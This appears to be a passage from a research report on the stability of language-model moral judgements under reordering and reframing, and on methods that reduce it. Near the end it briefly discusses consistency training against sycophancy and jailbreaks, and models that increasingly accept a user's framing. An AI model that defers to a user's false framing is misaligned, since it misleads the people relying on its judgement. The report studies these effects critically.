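In a majority vote, all year beats winter only, winter only beats closing, and closing beats all year, each by two groups to one. This cycle comes from the aggregation rule, not from a fault in the model. Snoswell and colleagues note that the combined judgements of reasonable people can be intransitive. A test of a full procedure should therefore check each stakeholder's view separately before checking the final verdict.

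### When a change of verdict is an error

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues also draw on the distinction between new facts and new presentation in *Nature* (2026), where they argue for testing moral competence, the ability to reach appropriate answers because of the considerations that matter. They distinguish it from moral performance, which is only producing appropriate answers. An article in UAB Reporter (2026), from the university of their co-author Joshua May, gives an example. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, though not when planning a surprise party, and it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary both morally relevant features, like the party, and irrelevant ones, like the day.

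A flip rate from irrelevant changes measures only how often the verdict changes when it shouldn't. A model that answered "keep open" whatever the facts would have a flip rate of zero, so a test also needs to report the share of cases in which the verdict failed to change when it should have. The table sorts some changes to the shelter case.

| Change | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| The answers are labelled "A" and "B" instead of "close" and "keep open" | No |
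| The shopkeepers move to the top of the list | No |
| The prompt describes a guest's night outdoors in vivid detail | Only if the detail adds information about the harm |
| The council leader's brother sleeps at the shelter | Not for the council, which has to be impartial |
| A second shelter opens next door | Possibly, but only towards closing |

The first two rows are easy, which is why Oh and Demberg's relabelled options are such clear evidence of a fault. The next two are harder, and they resemble the changes in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), by Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer. Each of their dilemmas pits a moral rule against a reason to break it, such as killing the leader of a gang to save hostages. They altered 302 dilemmas in up to three ways that psychologists have linked to shifts in human judgement:

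- The consequentialist version states the benefit of breaking the rule, for example preventing greater loss of life.
- The emotional version describes the suffering, for example with terrified screams.
- The relational version replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so the hostages become "your family".

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a choice between two actions and no stakeholder procedure. They sampled every version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question forms and two option orders, so chance and option order are unlikely to explain the results. Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5–15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

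Whether these shifts are errors depends on the version. Screams add little if the reader already knows that the hostages are in danger, so a shift there looks like a framing effect. The consequentialist version could either make the same fact explicit or add a new one about how many people would die. The relational version changes the facts. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, but the shift would be wrong under an impartial moral theory and under most rules for judges and councils. The same change of verdict could therefore be right for a private adviser and wrong for a public body. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much sensitivity is desirable. They describe three options: refusing to judge dilemmas, applying rules rigidly, and weighing context as people do.

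The study also lacks a control with irrelevant added words, as the paper acknowledges. Some of the 5–15 point shift could be a response to any added text, although this would not easily explain why nearly all the models moved in the same direction.

In a close case, both verdicts may be reasonable, and the error is then the difference in treatment rather than either verdict. If two towns have the same shelter and the same budget, but only one shelter closes, because a clerk listed the shopkeepers last, its guests can complain that they were treated differently for no good reason, and arguments for closing the shelter would not answer that complaint.

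### How people compare

People's moral judgements also change with wording and order. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions*, gave students variants of the trolley problem. They were more willing to act when the option mentioned the people it would save than when it mentioned the person it would kill. The order of the dilemmas also affected their answers.

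Expertise doesn't seem to prevent order and framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. The order of related scenarios influenced the philosophers' judgements at least as much as the other groups'. It even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study (2015), order and framing effects remained among philosophers who had been told to reflect carefully and among those who claimed expertise on the issue.

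These order effects come from one case influencing the next, which most tests of models rule out by starting a new conversation for every case. The order of reasons or parties within a single case is a closer match to those tests, and there are human results for it, though not on moral questions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the right person spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This suggests a preference for the earlier side, the opposite of the recency effect that Tennant and colleagues found in models across two messages.

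The evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants, because there were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order throughout. The 22-point gap therefore compares two stories with two others, and an unusually suspicious innocent character in one of them could account for much of it. A study would need to present each story in both orders to settle the question.

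A second paper from the same month found more position bias in people than in models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them choose songs from a list of 48 titles. Most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose about equally from every position. Position mattered much more in the human experiment that the study imitates, published in 2006, probably because few people read all 48 titles carefully.

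Popularity, by contrast, influenced the models more than it influenced people. When the list showed how many others had recommended each song, the models' choices moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's did. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the people listened to the songs while the models read lyrics. There is no single answer to whether models or people are more consistent. In Cheung and colleagues' study, most models also had a bias towards "no" that people lacked.

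Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of their dilemmas. The relational version shifted people's choices by 12 points, the emotional one by 11 and the consequentialist one by 8, whereas the consequentialist version had the largest effect on most models. If the participants were spread evenly, only about 33 judged each version of a dilemma, so the difference between 12 and 8 could be due to chance. The match between individual models and people is also uncertain. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 3 of the 18 correlations in the paper's main comparison do.

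### Does human inconsistency excuse the model?

If trained philosophers can't avoid order effects, it may seem unfair to demand that a model do so. This objection has some force when we are choosing whom to consult. If the council's officers would reverse 20% of their recommendations when the file was reordered, a model that reversed 10% would be an improvement in that respect.

A model's reversals are not good judgements just because people show order effects too. Philosophers treat their own order effects as a reason to trust their intuitions less, and the same reasoning applies to a model. Some human errors also cancel out, because many people are judging, and they read different files and have different habits. When thousands of councils use the same model, a bias towards whichever group comes last will push all their verdicts in the same direction.

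Models are also easier to check than people. An officer who has already recommended closure will remember it when the reordered file arrives. A model starts afresh in each new conversation, so the council can test the same case in 24 orders in a morning. Relying on an unstable verdict is harder to justify when checking is this easy.

### Consistent but wrong

When a question has one right answer and two possible verdicts, a flip proves that one of the two verdicts is wrong, though not which. The average error rate over the two versions is

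error rate = F/2 + B

where F is the flip rate and B is the share of cases in which the model is wrong both times. A flip rate of 10% therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 5%. It sets almost no upper limit, because B could be anything from 0 to 90%, and a consistency test can't detect it.

Bonagiri and colleagues looked for a link between consistency and accuracy on two question sets with known answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Falcon 7B was the most consistent of nine models but only 34% accurate, while Mistral 7B was less consistent and 57% accurate. The team concludes that consistency and accuracy are separate problems. These examples support that conclusion, but the claim that the two are uncorrelated is less secure. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With only nine models,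 even 0.62 is just short of statistical significance, so the data can't rule out a substantial link.

Moral dilemmas rarely have known answers from which to estimate B, so Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a model by whether it is reasonable, as people judge one another in a society with many moral views. One of their four criteria is consistency across similar cases. The others are that the model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, that it gives adequate reasons for them, and that its mistakes are understandable. A model that always sided with the shopkeepers could be perfectly consistent and still fail the other three.

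Snoswell and colleagues want the stated reasons for a verdict to be the ones that produced it, but none of the 69 studies they reviewed had tested this. The criterion matters most for structured judgements, whose main attraction is a record that people can check.

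## What reduces the sensitivity

The simplest way to make a verdict more stable is to repeat the judgement in several forms and average the results. Other methods change how the model reasons, how it answers or what it reads at each step. The most expensive methods retrain the model. Only some of the available tests used moral questions, and none measured verdicts in a full stakeholder procedure.

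### Averaging over orders

Running all 24 orders of the council's four stakeholder groups balances every position, but four well-chosen orders give most of the same benefit. Rotating the list, by moving the first group to the end each time, produces four orders in which each group appears once in each position, but most adjacent pairs stay the same. In the rotated lists below, the staff come directly after the guests three times out of four. If reading about the guests first makes the model's judgements more favourable to the staff, rotation preserves most of that effect.

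| Rotated lists | Balanced lists |
|---|---|
| Guests, staff, residents, shopkeepers | Guests, staff, shopkeepers, residents |
| Staff, residents, shopkeepers, guests | Staff, residents, guests, shopkeepers |
| Residents, shopkeepers, guests, staff | Residents, shopkeepers, staff, guests |
| Shopkeepers, guests, staff, residents | Shopkeepers, guests, residents, staff |

The balanced lists also put each group in each position once, and they put each group directly after every other group exactly once. Balancing requires no more lists than rotation does.

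An average can hide a judgement that depends on the order of the list. Suppose the model favours keeping the shelter open in 70% of runs. The figure might be 70% for each list, or it might be 95%, 95%, 85% and 5%. In the second case, the 5% comes from the list that puts the guests last, where the model nearly always favours closing the shelter. The council should therefore see the result for each list as well as the average.

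Interpreting differences between lists also requires enough runs per list. If the true rate were 70% for every list, ten runs per list would typically produce a gap of about 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest lists by chance alone. With a hundred runs per list, the gap would typically be about nine points.

The result can depend on whether the council averages verdicts or probabilities. Suppose a model favours closure with a probability of 90% in one order and 45% in the other. Taking a verdict from each order gives a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives 67.5% for closure. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on a simpler task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, averaging before taking a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, partly because a tie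 counted as half a correct answer. The gain was only 0.3 percentage points with GPT-4o, which, like Llama 3.1 8B, is now an old model.

However, converting Llama's averaged preference into a single choice made its answers overconfident and raised its mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the average as a number lowered the error to 0.222. For the council, "67.5% for closure" is more informative than "close".

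A stricter rule accepts a verdict only if it stays the same when the order changes. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) applied this rule to two Gemma 4 models, which chose the better argument in 15,000 pairs written by humans. The smaller model failed to choose the same argument in both orders for 33.5% of pairs, and the larger model for 10.7%. When their choices were consistent, the two models picked the argument that people preferred at similar rates, 78.5% and 80.4%. Where people barely preferred one argument, these rates were only 55% and 57%, so a consistent verdict in a close case may be little better than a guess.

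Averaging is cheap for short questions. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, estimates about $30 for 3,000 calls, or one cent each, so running each of four lists ten times would cost 40 cents. A structured judgement costs more because it generates much more text and may need many calls per run. Each additional factor multiplies the number of calls, so crossing the four lists with the eight question forms in Huang's design would take 320 calls for ten runs of each combination. Averaging over orders alone does not correct a slanted description, a padded list or a biased panel.

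### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers might be less affected by how a question is presented. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang found that reasoning shrank some biases but left others in place or rearranged them. On a scale where the largest possible bias is 1, reasoning moved the total yes/no bias towards zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the preference for the answer printed last (from −0.13 to −0.02), but the model still favoured one answer word over the other.

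Results from the two GPT models show why the total bias is a poor guide. GPT-5.6-Luna's total stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning setting, while its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A test that only reversed the question would have missed that improvement. GPT-5.4 mini's total rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at low effort, then fell to 0.11 at higher effort.

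Requesting reasoning does not guarantee that the model does any. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 generated no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, used a median of seven. Anyone who requests reasoning to reduce sensitivity should check how many reasoning tokens the model used.

Madur's experiment from spring 2026 tested rewording more directly, on short moral cases without stakeholder steps. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning on and off (or at its minimum, for Gemini). In both settings, every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to establish Madur's conclusion that these models are robust to paraphrase. A model that changed its verdict on 26% of such pairs would still match on all ten about 5% of the time.

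Reasoning reduced differences in verdicts between versions of a case that varied only in details such as a person's race, age or occupation. DeepSeek's verdicts differed in three of ten cases without reasoning and in one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two cases to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. These improvements are encouraging, but each rests on one or two cases.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) on everyday conflicts, and the models changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. The paper compares this with 12.4% for the models in its main study. That comparison is unfair to the reasoning models, because they judged the less stable sample used in the test of prompt formats. Reasoning did not remove the instability, but the result doesn't show whether it increased it.

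The reasoning text may still help to identify close cases. Some of it included an explicit check, such as reconsidering a first impression. When such checks appeared under all three prompt formats, the verdicts agreed across formats in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when no checks appeared. When one model checked itself on a story, the others did so on the same story 85.2% of the time. This suggests that difficult stories led to both the checks and the disagreement, and that the checks probably didn't cause the disagreement themselves.

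Step-by-step reasoning can also make order effects more severe. Wang and colleagues swapped the order of two replies and measured how far GPT-4o's preference between them moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average shift was almost the same when GPT-4o wrote an explanation before choosing (0.086) as when it didn't (0.087). But the average squared shift was 0.083 with the explanation and 0.037 without it. Squaring shrinks any partial shift, and the average with the explanation barely fell, so nearly all of that shift must have come from complete reversals, in about 8% of comparisons. Without the explanation, more comparisons shifted, but by less.

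A likely reason is that a model rarely contradicts an argument it has just written. A slight preference can determine which argument it writes, and that argument then makes the answer nearly certain. This matters for structured judgements, which produce pages of argument before the verdict.

The kind of intermediate step also matters. Having GPT-4o compare replies in pairs before ranking the whole list reduced the correlation between position and preference from 0.056 to 0.041, but it also reduced agreement with human ratings from 86.8% to 83.7%. Comparing stakeholders' claims in pairs might therefore weaken order effects but produce worse judgements.

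### Free-text answers and a second model

A model can't favour the word "yes" or the label "A" if the prompt offers neither. In one part of Huang's experiment, the model read a dilemma and its two possible courses of action, then stated its decision in its own words. A second model recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it had made no clear commitment, without judging the dilemma itself.

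Two families of classifier models classified the answers, which came from 21 model configurations. Both found a clear commitment to a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer committed to a decision at all. Changing the order or labels of the classifiers' own options reversed none of the decisions.

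The results also correlated with the models' stance as estimated from ratings, with a median of 0.87 across dilemmas. This matters because two classifiers can agree and both be wrong. The human check was more limited, with Huang alone reviewing a selection of difficult answers without seeing the classifiers' labels.

The method worked well partly because the task was easy to classify. Each prompt named two courses of action and asked for a decision, and the twenty dilemmas were established ones that may have been in the models' training data. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-advice test named no options and didn't ask for a verdict, and two human raters agreed on the verdict in only about two thirds of the answers they checked.

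In the shelter case, an open answer might be "Keep it open this winter, talk to the residents, and look for another site." A classifier that had to choose between "close" and "keep open" would record a decision the model didn't make. The council can reduce this problem by naming the options and asking the model to choose one. It can also let the classifier record "neither" or "unclear", in which case a person should read the answer.

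This measure requires one extra call per answer. It removes the biases of a fixed answer code, but the prompt still has to describe the case and present the two courses of action in some order.

### A separate call for each stakeholder

If a model writes all the stakeholders' concerns in one conversation, its entry for one group, such as guests, can influence its entry for another, such as shopkeepers. Using a separate call for each stakeholder, with the same facts in every call, prevents this. Software then collects the results. The order of the stakeholders can't affect the individual entries because no call contains a list of them.

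A final model that reads all the entries can bring the order effect back. Each call can instead return a score, and software can combine the scores. The scores then have to be comparable, which is difficult when each call leaves out the other groups. For example, a 7 for lost sleep and a 7 for a lost bed may not mean equally serious losses.

Wang and colleagues' experiments give some idea of this trade-off, although they scored chatbot replies. With GPT-4o, scoring each reply separately was 88.0% accurate, while choosing directly between two replies was 90.5% accurate. With Llama 3.1 8B, separate scoring was more accurate, at 79.3% against 76.8% for the best direct comparison. The researchers suggest that a model has to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both replies at once.

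Whole-number scores on a nine-point scale also produced many ties, in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, recovers some of the lost information. If a model assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the average is 7.4, which can break a tie with a reply that is almost certain to score 7. On the tied pairs, these averages identified the better reply about 70% of the time.

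Nobody appears to have compared separate and shared calls in a moral stakeholder procedure. Separate calls add modest overhead, since four groups need four calls that can run at the same time. The larger drawback may be that the answers leave out compromises, because a model answering as a resident can't offer one to guests its prompt doesn't mention.

### Listing the stakeholders before reading the user's account

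The shopkeepers' association could influence the list of stakeholders by giving its account first. To prevent this, the council can ask the model for the list in a prompt that states only that the town may close a 30-bed night shelter on a street with homes and shops. The model reads the association's account only after software has saved the list and its order.

The account may still reveal someone the first call missed. The council can allow additions if each comes with a reason and a checkable fact. A new name for an existing group goes under that group and shares its fixed weight. Adding a new group requires a decision about the weights, which a person should make openly.

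The procedure requires one extra call. Its logic is sound, but no direct evidence supports it. It also depends on neutral facts. "A street with homes and shops" already draws attention to residents and shopkeepers, and "the only shelter within forty kilometres" draws attention to people who may need a bed next month.

### Searching for missing voices

An independent list can still omit people. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that looks for them. It transcribes a discussion and gives the text to GPT-4o, which proposes three absent stakeholders, each with a biography. When the group selects one, the model writes what that person would agree with, what they would dispute and what the discussion has missed. It can also draft a question from their point of view.

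Nineteen students used the tool for part of an hour-long session during a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. The tool often suggested small-business owners or university building maintenance staff as stakeholders. The students strongly agreed that it had started discussion about missing perspectives, but found its questions less useful. Some groups put forward questions about the cost to local businesses that closely followed the tool's suggestions. They did not use most of its other questions, which were often too general or repeated what the students had already asked.

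The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the tool worked better than asking "Who isn't here?" Fulay and Roy also did not ask real business owners or staff whether the personas represented them fairly. One participant worried that the tool could become a poor substitute for inviting those people. The prompt also influenced the result because it suggested people from the area and required at least one person with little interest in sustainability.

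In structured judgement, the tool helps find stakeholders who were left out, but it doesn't make the verdict more stable. A search that finds three new stakeholders may change the verdict, and a second search may find three different ones. The council could run the search several times, look into everyone it finds, and settle the list before scoring begins. Giving the council a contact address for the residents' association would be more useful than simulating another resident.

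### Training a model to be consistent

All these measures leave the model itself unchanged. Consistency training instead adjusts it so that an irrelevant change to the prompt has less effect. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a clean prompt, such as a factual question, and record the model's answer y. They then add an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer, and train the model to give y anyway. Training minimises

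loss = −Σ log P(y | x)

where the sum runs over the altered prompts x. The loss is small when the model gives its original answer a high probability despite the cue. A second version of the method trains the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, to stay close to those for the clean prompt.

Both versions reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions about equally well in Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The version that trains on answers did not lower accuracy on ordinary questions. The test used multiple-choice questions with known answers, not moral questions.

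Removing a user's opinion from a prompt leaves an obvious clean version, but a list of four stakeholders has 24 possible orders, and none is an obvious baseline. If the model chooses to close the shelter only when the guests are listed last, training it on that answer would spread the unusual verdict to every order. A better target would be the average of the model's answers over all the orders, though this could still reinforce a bad judgement. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has.

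Training on many phrasings is also technically difficult because their effects can conflict. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that for 57% of a model's adjustable numbers, at least two phrasings of the same task pushed the number in opposite directions. Suppose four phrasings would change one of these numbers by +3, +2, +1 and −2. Ordinary training averages all four to get +1. Sadrieh's methods average only the changes in the dominant direction, which gives +2.

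These methods nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same example in models whose parameters could all be adjusted, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more phrasings raised accuracy more but did not reliably reduce that variation. A method that penalised different answers to different phrasings improved consistency on the training tasks but not on new ones. The tests covered general language tasks.

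On average, 54% of the variation came from the particular combination of phrasing and example. A phrasing that works well for one case can therefore work badly for another, which limits how much the council can gain from searching for a single best prompt.

### Fewer order flips, but not better judgement

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues came closest to testing consistency training on moral questions, although they rewarded good arguments rather than consistent verdicts. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and had the smaller Gemma 4 model argue each one from five ethical perspectives. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, then judged every pair in both orders. Arguments that won more often earned a higher reward, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order.

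The team then tested the model on other moral questions. They also tried putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt instead of training it.

| Measure | Original model | After training | Four chosen examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
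| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the flips in ambiguous cases, but the model sided with the narrator about as often as before. It accepted the user's framing more often and became slightly worse at understanding fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the premises in the prompt.

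Part of the fall in flips may come from the model answering more consistently from run to run, rather than from weaker order effects. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some verdicts would change even if the order stayed the same. A model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time will give different answers in about 15% of pairs of runs, and one that gives it 97% of the time will do so in about 6%. These rates assume no order effect, yet they are close to the flip rates before and after training. Reruns in the same order would show how much of the fall comes from weaker order effects.

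The gain also did not extend to comparing human-written arguments, where reversing their order changed the trained model's choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The team trained only one size of model, and each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

The four examples took far fewer resources than training and reduced flips even further. Arbitrary examples also reduced flips, to 4.3%, but only the chosen ones made the model side with the narrator less. The chosen examples also led it to call 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, up from 5. Their largest drawback was that the rate of accepted framing rose to 29%. If the shopkeepers' association writes that the shelter caused the broken windows, a model with these examples might give the same verdict in every order and accept the claim each time.
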